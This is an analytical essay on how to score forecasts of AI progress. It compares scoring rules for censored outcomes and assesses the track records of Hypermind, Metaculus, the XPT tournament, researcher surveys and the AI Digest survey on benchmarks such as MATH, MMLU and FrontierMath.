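The count identifies both bad forecasters at once. The cut-off CRPS detects the fast one quickly, but after two years the forecaster who is five times too slow scores only 12% worse than the ideal one. The difference grows to 65% after ten years. For short records, this score is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecaster was too slow, and the count is the better tool, as long as there are many questions and they are not too correlated.

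### Scores for censored data

Statisticians have proposed several scores for censored outcomes, and a popular one, the survival-CRPS, is improper. Avati and colleagues introduced it in 2020. If the event hasn't happened, the score adds up $F(t)^2$ until the scoring date, as described above. But if the event happened at $T$, the score adds $(1 - F(t))^2$ over all later dates, including those after the scoring date.

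Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that the survival-CRPS can give a false forecast a better score than the true distribution. Probability placed after the scoring date worsens the score if the event has already happened and doesn't improve it if the event hasn't. With a fixed scoring date, the best strategy is therefore to claim that the event is certain to have happened by then, whatever one believes. In one of their simulated examples, the true distribution scored 3.9 and a false one 1.6, with lower scores better. The problem is worse for forecasts of AI milestones, because if a forecaster gives any probability to "never", $F$ never reaches 100%, and the survival-CRPS is infinite if the event happens.

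The 100 milestones show how large the distortion is. The last row is for a forecaster who matches the correct forecast for dates before the scoring date but predicts that every remaining milestone will arrive on that date.

| Expected score after two years | Cut-off CRPS (lower is better) | Survival-CRPS (lower is better) | Censored log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 5 years (right) | 0.21 | 0.71 | −0.72 |
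| Median of 1 year | 0.47 | 0.48 | −1.30 |
| Median of 25 years | 0.24 | 4.1 | −0.92 |
| Right until today, then certain | 0.21 | 0.21 | minus infinity |

The survival-CRPS gives a better score to the forecaster who is five times too fast than to the one who is right. The cut-off CRPS gives the first and last rows the same score, which is correct because they differ only about the future.

Rindt and colleagues recommend an alternative, the censored log score, and prove that it is proper. If the event has happened, it is the ordinary log score, $\ln f(T)$; if not, it is $\ln(1 - F(c))$, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to "later than today or never". It separates slow forecasters from good ones sooner than the cut-off CRPS does. But like the ordinary log score, it depends on the assumed tails, so the cut-off CRPS is the safer main score for forecasts stated as a few quantiles.

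Rindt and colleagues found that a common version of the Brier score for censored data can also be improper. Patients leave a study at different times, so statisticians weight the remaining patients to make up for those who left, and wrong weights distort the score. Scoring AI forecasts usually doesn't require weights, because every question is scored on the same date. The problem returns if a question drops out for reasons related to its answer, which has begun to happen with METR's time horizons.

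### The Olympiad gold medal

In 2022 XPT participants forecast the year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high school students. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced models that had solved five of the six problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

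The outcome is slightly ambiguous. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* describes the medals as unofficial and the test as a computerized approximation of the exam, so a strict reader could have left the question open. The Institute counted the result, which seems right, since the question was meant to track mathematical ability and the score was at gold level.

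If the two percentages are read as the chance of a gold by the end of 2025, a CRPS cut off on the day of the announcement would have been close to zero for both groups, because both had correctly given a gold a low probability over the almost three years before it. After the announcement, the penalty grows by about 0.95 per year for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, reaching very roughly 1.3 and 1.2 years by December 2026. The exact figures are a little lower and depend on the probability that each group gave to 2026. The log score separates the groups more clearly, because the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability, which is a lead of 1.3 nats on one question.

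The early Olympiad result badly surprised both groups, but one surprise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question was added to the record only when the event happened. Someone who correctly gave ten independent milestones a 2.3% chance each would have a 21% chance of seeing at least one arrive. Across the Institute's four AI progress questions, the Olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts gave 24.6%. Without the Olympiad, the figures are 12.2% and 30.0%, so the early arrival made the record look only slightly worse. Date questions still open in 2026, such as the XPT's question on the first publicly known advanced AI, aren't in the average.

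### The researcher surveys

The largest set of date forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the 2023 round included 2,778 researchers and that almost all its questions were the same as before, which makes the rounds easy to compare.

The surveys ask some respondents for the year by which arrival reaches a given probability, and others for the probability of arrival by a given year. The years are quantiles and can be scored with the cut-off WIS, while the probabilities need a Brier score at each given year once it has passed. Scoring a survey's published curve instead also scores the analysts' choices of how to fit and combine the answers, which Adamczewski examined.

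The result that has attracted the most attention is about mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 round, with over 1,000 respondents, the median estimate for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, "like a Millennium problem", was about 2054. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry, one of a quick series of results that Fortune (2026) describes. In September 2026, by Todd's account, AI solved a Millennium problem. The milestone was reached four months earlier if any long-standing problem counts, but that difference is small compared with the median's error of about 28 years.

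Wording matters more when comparing this survey with other forecasts of the same kind of event.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, like a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists in solving one | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, question opened October 2024 | AI working independently settles a Millennium problem, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Median December 2035 |

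Metaculus's event is the hardest to satisfy but had the earliest median date, so differences in wording can't explain why the researchers' date was so late. (Metaculus's page shows only 17 forecasters, who may have changed their forecasts since 2024.) The journal requirement does affect the outcome date. In July 2026, an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. Journal review takes much longer, so Metaculus's forecasters had to predict the pace of peer review as well as AI progress.

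LEAP's 60% forecast for an event by 2040 has already resolved "yes", so its Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The score should stay out of the record until the other questions about 2040 resolve. Adding it now would bring back the selection error, because a question with that deadline can't resolve "no" for another fourteen years.

A median or average date is not enough to score the researchers' forecasts, because the score depends on the low end of each person's distribution. If the waiting time were exponential with a median of 30 years, the chance of an arrival by September 2026 would have been about 4%. But if most respondents also said there was almost no chance before 2035, the forecast was far worse.

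The mathematics question is also famous because it resolved early. Out of twenty independent milestones with correct 30-year medians, about one would arrive within two years. A fair test adds up the forecast probabilities of arrival by the end of 2026 for every milestone in the December 2024 round and compares the total with the number that arrived. Mathematics would count as one milestone in that test, however many conjectures were settled in 2026.

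The same caution applies to praise. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for it, but picking him out after the event, as newspapers did with the economists of 2008, doesn't show that he is a good forecaster. That depends on his other forecasts, including those for things that haven't happened.

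### LEAP's eight-hour tasks

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR's time horizons. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

The experts' date forecast can be checked against another of their answers in the same survey, without waiting for the outcome. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 implied 1.2 doublings in eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, but the experts' median date allows three to four years for it. Medians of separate answers can come from different people, and some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but more likely many of them answered the date question without working out what their other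 answer implied. The superforecasters' answers are more consistent, implying one to two years for the same increase.

A scorer can use this link when choosing questions. "When will the horizon reach eight hours?" and "How long will the horizon be at the end of 2028?" are about the same curve, but the second has a definite resolution date and can't be censored. Survey designers who need a track record soon should prefer the second form.

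METR's May 2026 figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. The horizon would reach eight hours around late October 2026 if it doubles every four months, or around late February 2027 if it doubles every seven. Either date would be well ahead of all three medians. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times behind METR's figures barely changes the doubling times, but that a systematic error in those completion times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or roughly five to eight months of progress at those speeds. It is therefore sensible to score the question with both the earliest and the latest plausible dates and report both results. The difference will be small against medians of 2028 and 2030, but it could decide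 a yes-or-no question about whether the horizon reaches eight hours by the end of 2026.

There may never be a clear crossing date. METR doesn't test every model, sometimes publishes long after a release, and since May 2026 has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model's 50% horizon is always longer than its 80% horizon, so a model that reaches eight hours at 80% will probably be in the unreliable range at 50%, where the fitted curve is least certain. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

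The standard methods for missing data fail when a measure stops being reliable before the milestone's date is settled. Rindt and colleagues' proof assumes that the time at which observation stops carries no information about the event, but here observation becomes difficult because the event is close. If a scorer recorded "not yet measured" as "not yet happened", forecasters who correctly expected fast progress would lose points. Stopping the score at METR's last reliable measurement isn't much better, since those forecasters would keep their penalties from the years before the milestone was reached and lose the credit for the years after it. The scorer should instead settle the date on the best remaining evidence, such as a successor test or a panel's judgment, and publish the rule for doing so while the outcome is still in doubt.

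## Scoring the benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

A benchmark question with a fixed deadline always gets an outcome, so benchmark forecasts were among the first AI forecasts that anyone could score. There are still few of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's weaknesses. The early record comes mostly from the Hypermind contest, Metaculus and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and it relies heavily on two benchmarks.

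Cotra describes both benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from high school competitions. When it came out in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of them, and the computer science undergraduates its creators tested solved between 40% and 90%. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from sources such as practice exams. Random guessing scores about 25%, and Cotra puts expert level at 89.8%.

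### Hypermind's forecasts for June 2022

Steinhardt's contest opened in August 2021 with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. It also covered adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model still recognizes images altered to fool it, and Something Something v2, which tests whether a model recognizes actions in video.

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 30, 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
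| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU results were far in the upper tails of the crowd's distributions. According to Cotra, the crowd had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The other two results were also in the tails, but the crowd had given them a non-negligible probability.

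These forecasts were bad, but they beat a no-change baseline. The best scores when the contest opened were 6.9% on MATH and about 44% on MMLU, so a forecast of no progress would have missed by 43 points on MATH and 24 on MMLU. The crowd missed by 38 points on MATH and 10 on MMLU. Steinhardt would have done worse than the crowd, because he had found its MATH forecasts surprisingly aggressive.

Hypermind has a good record on other subjects. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analyzes the 1,141 markets the company resolved in twelve years. Grouped into five-point bins, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than one point on average. This is the company's own analysis. It needn't conflict with the benchmark record, because a few AI questions hardly affect an average over 1,141 markets.

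### Steinhardt's quantiles for June 2023

After that first round, Steinhardt published his own forecasts in a July 2022 post, *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He and his research group spent an hour listing considerations and turning them into percentiles. The best scores on June 30, 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Anyone can score his published percentiles against these results with the pinball loss.

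| Level | MATH forecast | Loss at 69.6 | | Level | MMLU forecast | Loss at 86.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 1.46 | | 18% | 74 | 2.23 |
| 33% | 66 | 1.19 | | 25% | 77 | 2.35 |
| 50% | 73 | 1.70 | | 50% | 82 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 84 | 2.88 | | 75% | 89 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 90 | 2.04 | | | | |
| Twice the mean | | 3.7 | | | | 3.7 |

On each benchmark, he scored the same as someone who was certain of a single value and missed by 3.7 points. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the forecasts use different quantile levels, and the MMLU forecast stops at the 75th percentile, which leaves his upper tail untested. Linear interpolation puts the outcomes at his 42nd and 66th percentiles. *AI forecasting two years in*, his own evaluation, gives the 41st and 66th.

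Comparing this result with simple rules and the two crowds gives a sense of how good it was. The table compares medians because they are available for nearly everyone.

| Forecast made in July 2022 | MATH (result 69.6) | Error | MMLU (result 86.4) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3 | 19.3 | 67.5 | 18.9 |
| Trend in points per month | 85.1 | 15.5 | 81.9 | 4.5 |
| Hypermind | 64.1 | 5.5 | 72.5 | 13.9 |
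| Metaculus | 74 | 4.4 | about 82 | about 4 |
| Steinhardt | 73 | 3.4 | 82 | 4.4 |

The trend row uses Steinhardt's own estimates of past progress, 2.9 points a month on MATH and 1.2 on MMLU. His median was no better than the straight line on MMLU, but it was far better on MATH because he explicitly allowed for a slowdown. He had seen on other benchmarks that progress usually slows after a huge early gain, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise 60% as fast as before. Applying that guess alone to the trend gives a forecast of 71%.

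Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was already clearly too low when the crowd made it. Google's Minerva was much better than the record holder, DeepMind's Chinchilla, on the third of MMLU that covers science and mathematics. Using the better model for each part would have given 74.2%, already above the 72.5% that the crowd forecast for a year later. Another model, Flan-PaLM, reached 75.2% that October.

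Hypermind's contest stayed open until August 14, a month after Steinhardt posted his forecasts and criticized that median, but the result was still far outside the crowd's final distribution. The crowd did better on MATH, where Steinhardt judged its forecast better than his own because it was narrower and still contained the result.

Hypermind's crowd therefore missed three of its four language benchmark outcomes in two years, and all three outcomes were above its 90% intervals. If those intervals were calibrated on both benchmarks, the chance of at least one miss in each of the two years would be between 1% and 4%, depending on how closely the benchmarks move together. This is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence on this kind of question. The evidence for or against Steinhardt's calibration is much weaker because he has only two outcomes.

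Steinhardt's success and Metaculus's are also not independent. His first draft for MATH had a median of 71, and he raised his forecast after looking at the Metaculus community's, which had a median of 74 and a 75th percentile of 83. On the four quantile levels that both versions share, the draft scores 3.4 and the published version 3.9, so the adjustment made his score slightly worse. *AI forecasting two years in* ranks Metaculus a little ahead of him because its forecast for MMLU was higher than his, and both were too low.

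The MATH outcome depended on an eligibility rule. The paper that set the record also described a way of choosing among many attempted solutions that added about 10 points, but this method used training data that the question did not allow. A result near 80% would have been at about Steinhardt's 68th percentile instead of the 41st, turning his small overestimate into an underestimate. He also resolved ambiguous cases on this question himself, which he called "a bit sketchy". The rule was clear in advance, so there is little reason to doubt the 69.6%, but it would be better for forecasters not to judge their own questions.

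His published reasoning allows a check that few forecasters make possible. He had listed sources of improvement and how much each might add, and a year later he compared the list with what had happened:

- He had expected about 4 points from training at the right ratio of data to model size, a couple from a larger model, and 3 to 5, possibly 10, from better step-by-step reasoning.
- He afterwards attributed about 4 points to the training ratio, 5 to size, 2 to extra training data and 8 to step-by-step reasoning, minus 1 for less specialized mathematical data.

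He had forgotten that larger models also get more data, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respect. The breakdown is his own guess, since the developer published few details. It still suggests that the good MATH forecast did not come from two large errors canceling out.

### Final forecasts and early ones

Metaculus pages can make a crowd look much better at forecasting than it was. For *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, Metaculus lists community quartiles of 85.6, 86.6 and 87.9 and a result of 86.4, which puts the outcome at about the 45th percentile of an extremely narrow forecast. But that forecast mostly describes a result that had already appeared. The crowd would hardly have been so sure before GPT-4's score of 86.4% came out in March 2023, and its median in July 2022 was about 82.

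The accuracy of the community's final forecast for MATH also doesn't show how well anyone foresaw the progress. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked for the best result before 2025 and drew 76 forecasters. The community's last forecast was 95%, within a fifth of a point of the 94.8% at which the question resolved, but people had been updating their forecasts for three years. Metaculus' own "spot" score for the question instead uses forecasts from December 15, 2021, two days after it opened.

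For longer horizons, the medians from a known date are more informative.

| Forecast | Median for mid-2024 | Median for mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind on MATH, August 2021 | | 52% |
| Metaculus on MATH, July 2022 | 83% | 88% |
| Metaculus on MATH, August 2023 | 88.9% | |
| Metaculus on MMLU, July 2022 | 88% | 93% |
| Metaculus on MMLU, August 2023 | 90.2% | |

Official outcomes for these dates have been slow to appear. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed on June 29, 2025, and was scheduled to resolve on August 29. In October 2025 its page still listed it as awaiting resolution.

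A scorer can use bounds in the meantime, because the best score to date never falls. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024, and a comment under it had ruled out calculators, so a question with the same or looser rules must have an outcome of at least 94.8% for June 2025. Metaculus' July 2022 median of 88% was too low by at least 6.8 points, implying an error rate of 12% when the best model's was 5.2% or less. Hypermind's 52% was too low by at least 42.8 points, and models had passed it by June 2023, two years early. For June 2024, the outcome lies between 69.6% and 94.8%, a range too wide to judge a median of 83%.

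The Metaculus community's forecasts were close at one year and too low at three. One MATH question is weak evidence, but Hypermind's forecasts erred in the same direction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in the subjects the tournament covered. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, discussed the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, and had incentives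 to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They could not update their forecasts after October 31, 2022, which makes the tournament easier to score than a platform where forecasts keep changing.

Numerical questions asked for a median and for outer percentiles such as the 5th and 95th. For MATH in 2024, the AI experts' final median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile was 55%, even though Minerva's score of 50.3% came out at about that time. By the end they had raised it to somewhere between 89% and 95%, evidently helped by discussion and about three more months. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

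When Steinhardt compared the groups in August 2023, the 2024 outcomes were unknown, so he used the current Metaculus forecast in their place. Metaculus then gave these chances that the 2024 result would exceed each group's 95th percentile:

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | |

A calibrated 95th percentile should have 5% of outcomes above it. Scoring forecasters against a Metaculus forecast instead of actual outcomes is a reasonable stopgap, because Metaculus had a year of extra information. However, a group that forecast 2024 more accurately than Metaculus would have looked overconfident.

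The Forecasting Research Institute later published the probabilities that each group had given to what happened.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The ratio for the Olympiad gold medal was 3.7. For a numerical outcome, "the probability of what happened" presumably means the chance of a score at least that high, because the chance of any exact value is close to zero. Checking these figures also requires the same outcome that other scorers use, and the MATH outcome probably differs.

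If the AI experts' forecast was roughly normal, with a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, its standard deviation was about 9 points, and 21.4% is the chance of a score above 87%. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8%, and the same forecast gives only about a 5% chance of a higher score. The superforecasters' 9.3% also suggests a result below 94.8%, since their 95th percentile was no higher than 95% and probably several points lower. Most likely, the Institute used an earlier date in 2024 or stricter rules about which results count. It may also have averaged the individual forecasters' probabilities, which would widen the group's distribution and raise the chance of extreme outcomes. If 94.8% is the right outcome, both groups did considerably worse on MATH than the table suggests.

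### Poor on AI, ordinary on average

The Institute's 2025 accuracy report covers 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. They concern AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations of participants' scores, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and it was not statistically significant.

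This seems hard to reconcile with experts giving the AI results two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. Part of the explanation is that there were few AI questions. The four AI outcomes that the Institute highlights are about a tenth of the 38. If the experts led by a full standard deviation on those four, the superforecasters would draw level overall with a lead of only 0.12 standard deviations on the other 34.

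Climate technology shows where some of that lead could have come from.

| 2024 outcome | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes per year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Domain experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. The faster forecasts were closer to the truth in AI, and the slower ones were closer in climate technology. On hydrogen, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were more so. The AI results therefore don't show that experts are more accurate than generalists in every field. Experts' accuracy was counted in their own domain, so the AI and climate experts were different people, and the pattern may reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect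 their own field to move quickly.

Standardizing can also hide how large the AI misses were. If a scorer standardizes each question separately, a question on which every participant gave 1% to 3% to an event that didn't happen counts as much as one on which some participants were 40 points off. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The comparison with simple rules has the same limits. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extrapolates the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events and slow-moving quantities. On MATH, however, the no-change rule would have done much worse than the AI experts. It would have predicted 50.3% for 2024, at least 36 points too low even on the lower reading of the outcome, while the experts' median was 7 to 15 points too low.

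The choice of scale again matters when comparing a trend forecast for MATH with the experts' forecasts. Adding 2.9 points a month from June 2022 gives a score above 100% before the end of 2023, so the trend has to be extrapolated in log-odds, which gives about 99% for the end of 2024. The outcome was 94.8%, so the trend missed by about 4.5 points and the experts' median by 14.8. In log-odds, where a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5% counts as real progress, the experts were closer, missing by 1.5 compared with 2.1 for the trend.

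The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile of participants to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median helps much less when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as the superforecasters did on AI, than when some people are too high and others too low. The gain of one standard deviation is therefore probably a poor guide to what pooling adds on AI questions.

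The report also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found earlier that the forecasters most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Accurate forecasts of MATH or MMLU results therefore give little reason to trust or dismiss a forecaster's views on catastrophe.

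### Were the experts better calibrated?

Steinhardt concluded that the AI experts had done better than the superforecasters but were probably overconfident in the tails. He ranked Metaculus and himself highest, then the experts, then the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The later results support the experts' lead on AI, but three benchmarks are very little evidence of whether the experts were better calibrated.

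One test treats each probability in the Institute's table as the upper tail of the group's forecast and converts it to a number of standard deviations. For the superforecasters, the outcomes were 1.32, 1.46 and 0.84 standard deviations above the center, and for the experts 0.79, 0.67 and 0.16. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two errors, the combined surprise is

$$z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + z_3}{\sqrt{3 + 6\rho}}.$$

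The table shows how often a calibrated group would be surprised at least this much by fast progress.

| | Independent benchmarks | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.8% | 10% |
| Domain experts | 17% | 28% |

All three benchmarks test language models, and a single family of better models raised the scores on all of them, so the right-hand column is closer to the truth. A calibrated group would see three results like these one time in ten, which is only a reason to suspect the superforecasters' calibration. If the benchmarks were independent, the results would show that it was poor. Counting surprises in either direction doubles every figure. Adding the Olympiad would make both groups look worse, but it would bring back the bias from including a date question only because it resolved early.

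The direct comparison between the groups is just as fragile. Multiplying the three ratios gives a factor of 17 in favor of the experts' forecasts, but this treats the benchmarks as three separate pieces of evidence. If they amount to about one, the factor is nearer the average ratio, 2.6, and chance often produces a lead that large.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports only five AI domain experts on one of the tournament's AI questions, compared with 27 to 32 superforecasters. If individual medians are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the median of five people is more than twice as noisy as the median of thirty. Replacing one expert could have noticeably changed the group's forecast. For this reason, some analyses of the tournament pool AI specialists with other experts, so their "expert" group includes people who don't work on AI.

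The experts' intervals on MATH were narrower than Steinhardt's, with a 95th percentile 15 points above their median. Steinhardt's median was almost the same, at 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 17 points above it, a difference he credited to practice at calibration. If the outcome is 94.8%, it falls below both 95th percentiles, by 0.2 points for the experts and 2.7 for Steinhardt. The mean pinball loss over the median and 95th percentile is then 3.7 for the experts and 3.6 for Steinhardt. These nearly equal scores hardly show that the experts' intervals were wide enough, since an outcome just over 0.2 points higher would have exceeded their 95th percentile.

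All three benchmark outcomes were higher than the groups' medians, so the experts' lead could be due entirely to their higher medians. Adding ten points to every superforecaster quantile would have improved the superforecasters' score without making them any better at judging uncertainty. The set doesn't test the lower half of anyone's distribution, where narrow intervals around an optimistic median hurt scores the most. The hydrogen and carbon capture questions did test it for climate experts, who did badly on them.

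The AI experts seem to have had a better central estimate of language model progress in 2022, but their calibration remains unknown. More data on these benchmarks will not help much. The remaining XPT questions about MATH and MMLU concern 2030, and because the best MATH score had reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, forecasters can disagree by only about five points on that benchmark.

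## Scoring the benchmark forecasts made since late 2024

Models score close to the maximum on MATH and MMLU, but they still had most of the scale left to cover on the benchmarks that people have forecast since late 2024. The largest set of these forecasts comes from the AI Digest survey, whose 421 respondents predicted the best scores of 2025. The rest of the record consists of a Metaculus question on FrontierMath, the LEAP panel's benchmark questions, and published reviews in which Cotra, Todd and the *AI 2027* team assess their own predictions.

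### The AI Digest survey

The survey mostly tested people who already expected fast progress, rather than a cross-section of AI experts. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the organizers, reports that most respondents came through posts on X and the AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

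| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the gain foreseen | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% | 76.5% of 132 |

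The share of the gain foreseen averages 90%. It is the median forecast's rise above the starting score, divided by the actual rise. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median missed by 10 points on average, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 40. The trend extrapolation by Pimpale and colleagues did slightly better than the median on Cybench but far worse on RE-Bench.

Cybench was the biggest miss, and the outdated starting score contributed to it. If respondents had added the same 27 points to o1's 45%, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two other causes. Some respondents judged the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate the trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny this would bring.

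Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies tune their models for this benchmark, and that scores tend to saturate quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and isn't sure why scores stopped at 81%. Together, all the models it has run solved 87% of the problems, so the median respondent expected one model to do about as well as all of them combined.

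### Two FrontierMath crowds in one median

The FrontierMath median was off by only 0.7 points, but largely because of when people happened to answer. Epoch AI puts the median before the o3 announcement "around 30%" below the outcome and the median after it around 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that the earlier median was below o3's 24%. The median was therefore about 11% among early respondents and about 51% among later ones.

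About a third of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement. If the same was true of the FrontierMath question and nearly all the early forecasts were below 40%, only about a quarter of the later ones were, so the pooled median was roughly the later group's 25th percentile. Forecasters would have appeared to underestimate the score by a factor of four if the survey had closed just before the announcement, and to overestimate it by 10 points if it had opened just after. A scorer should score the two groups separately and not credit anyone with an error of 0.7.

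### Intervals, risk ratings and ranks

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each median. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 valid intervals (81%) contained the outcome. Few groups of forecasters have had coverage this close to the stated level. On Cybench, the median was 20 points too low, but 70% of the intervals still contained the outcome, so many of them must have been wide. Coverage on FrontierMath was 76.5%, which is low for a question with such an accurate median, probably because many early respondents' intervals ended below 40%.

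The 81% is weaker evidence than a sample of 684 intervals would normally provide, because the intervals come from volunteers and cover only five outcomes from a single year. The average could also mix people whose intervals almost always contain the outcome with people whose intervals contain it half the time. Five intervals are too few to judge an individual, since a calibrated person would get all five right 33% of the time and three or fewer right 26% of the time. The OSWorld figure may also predate Epoch AI's revision of that outcome.

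The organizers also collected forecasts of AI revenue and public concern, dates for human-level AI, written explanations, and probabilities that OpenAI would raise its danger ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, and those two forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14. Counting the disputed third question as a "yes" raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time.

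The survey's leaderboard scores run from about −6 to 2, and a typical respondent is close to 0. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but scored about the same, with averages of −0.014 and 0.059. Lifland chose the scoring method and decided the outcomes, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of his colleagues did well:

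| | Rank among all 413 | Rank within group |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 8th of 275 who answered after o3 |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 14th of 275 who answered after o3 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 8th of 138 who answered before o3 |

These ranks show that a single leaderboard partly rewards people for answering late. Thirteen of the 15 people ahead of Larsen answered after the announcement. Kokotajlo's ranks imply that seven of the top 40 answered before it. If timing made no difference, about 13 of the top 40 would be early respondents, and chance would produce seven or fewer only about 2% of the time.

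### Cotra's own record

Cotra placed third despite answering a week before the o3 announcement, so she must be one of the two early respondents in the top 15. She did better than almost everyone, including most of the people who had seen o3's results, but that doesn't mean her benchmark forecasts were unbiased. When she reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too bullish on benchmarks. She overestimated nearly all of them except FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast. Her worst error was an underestimate of revenue.

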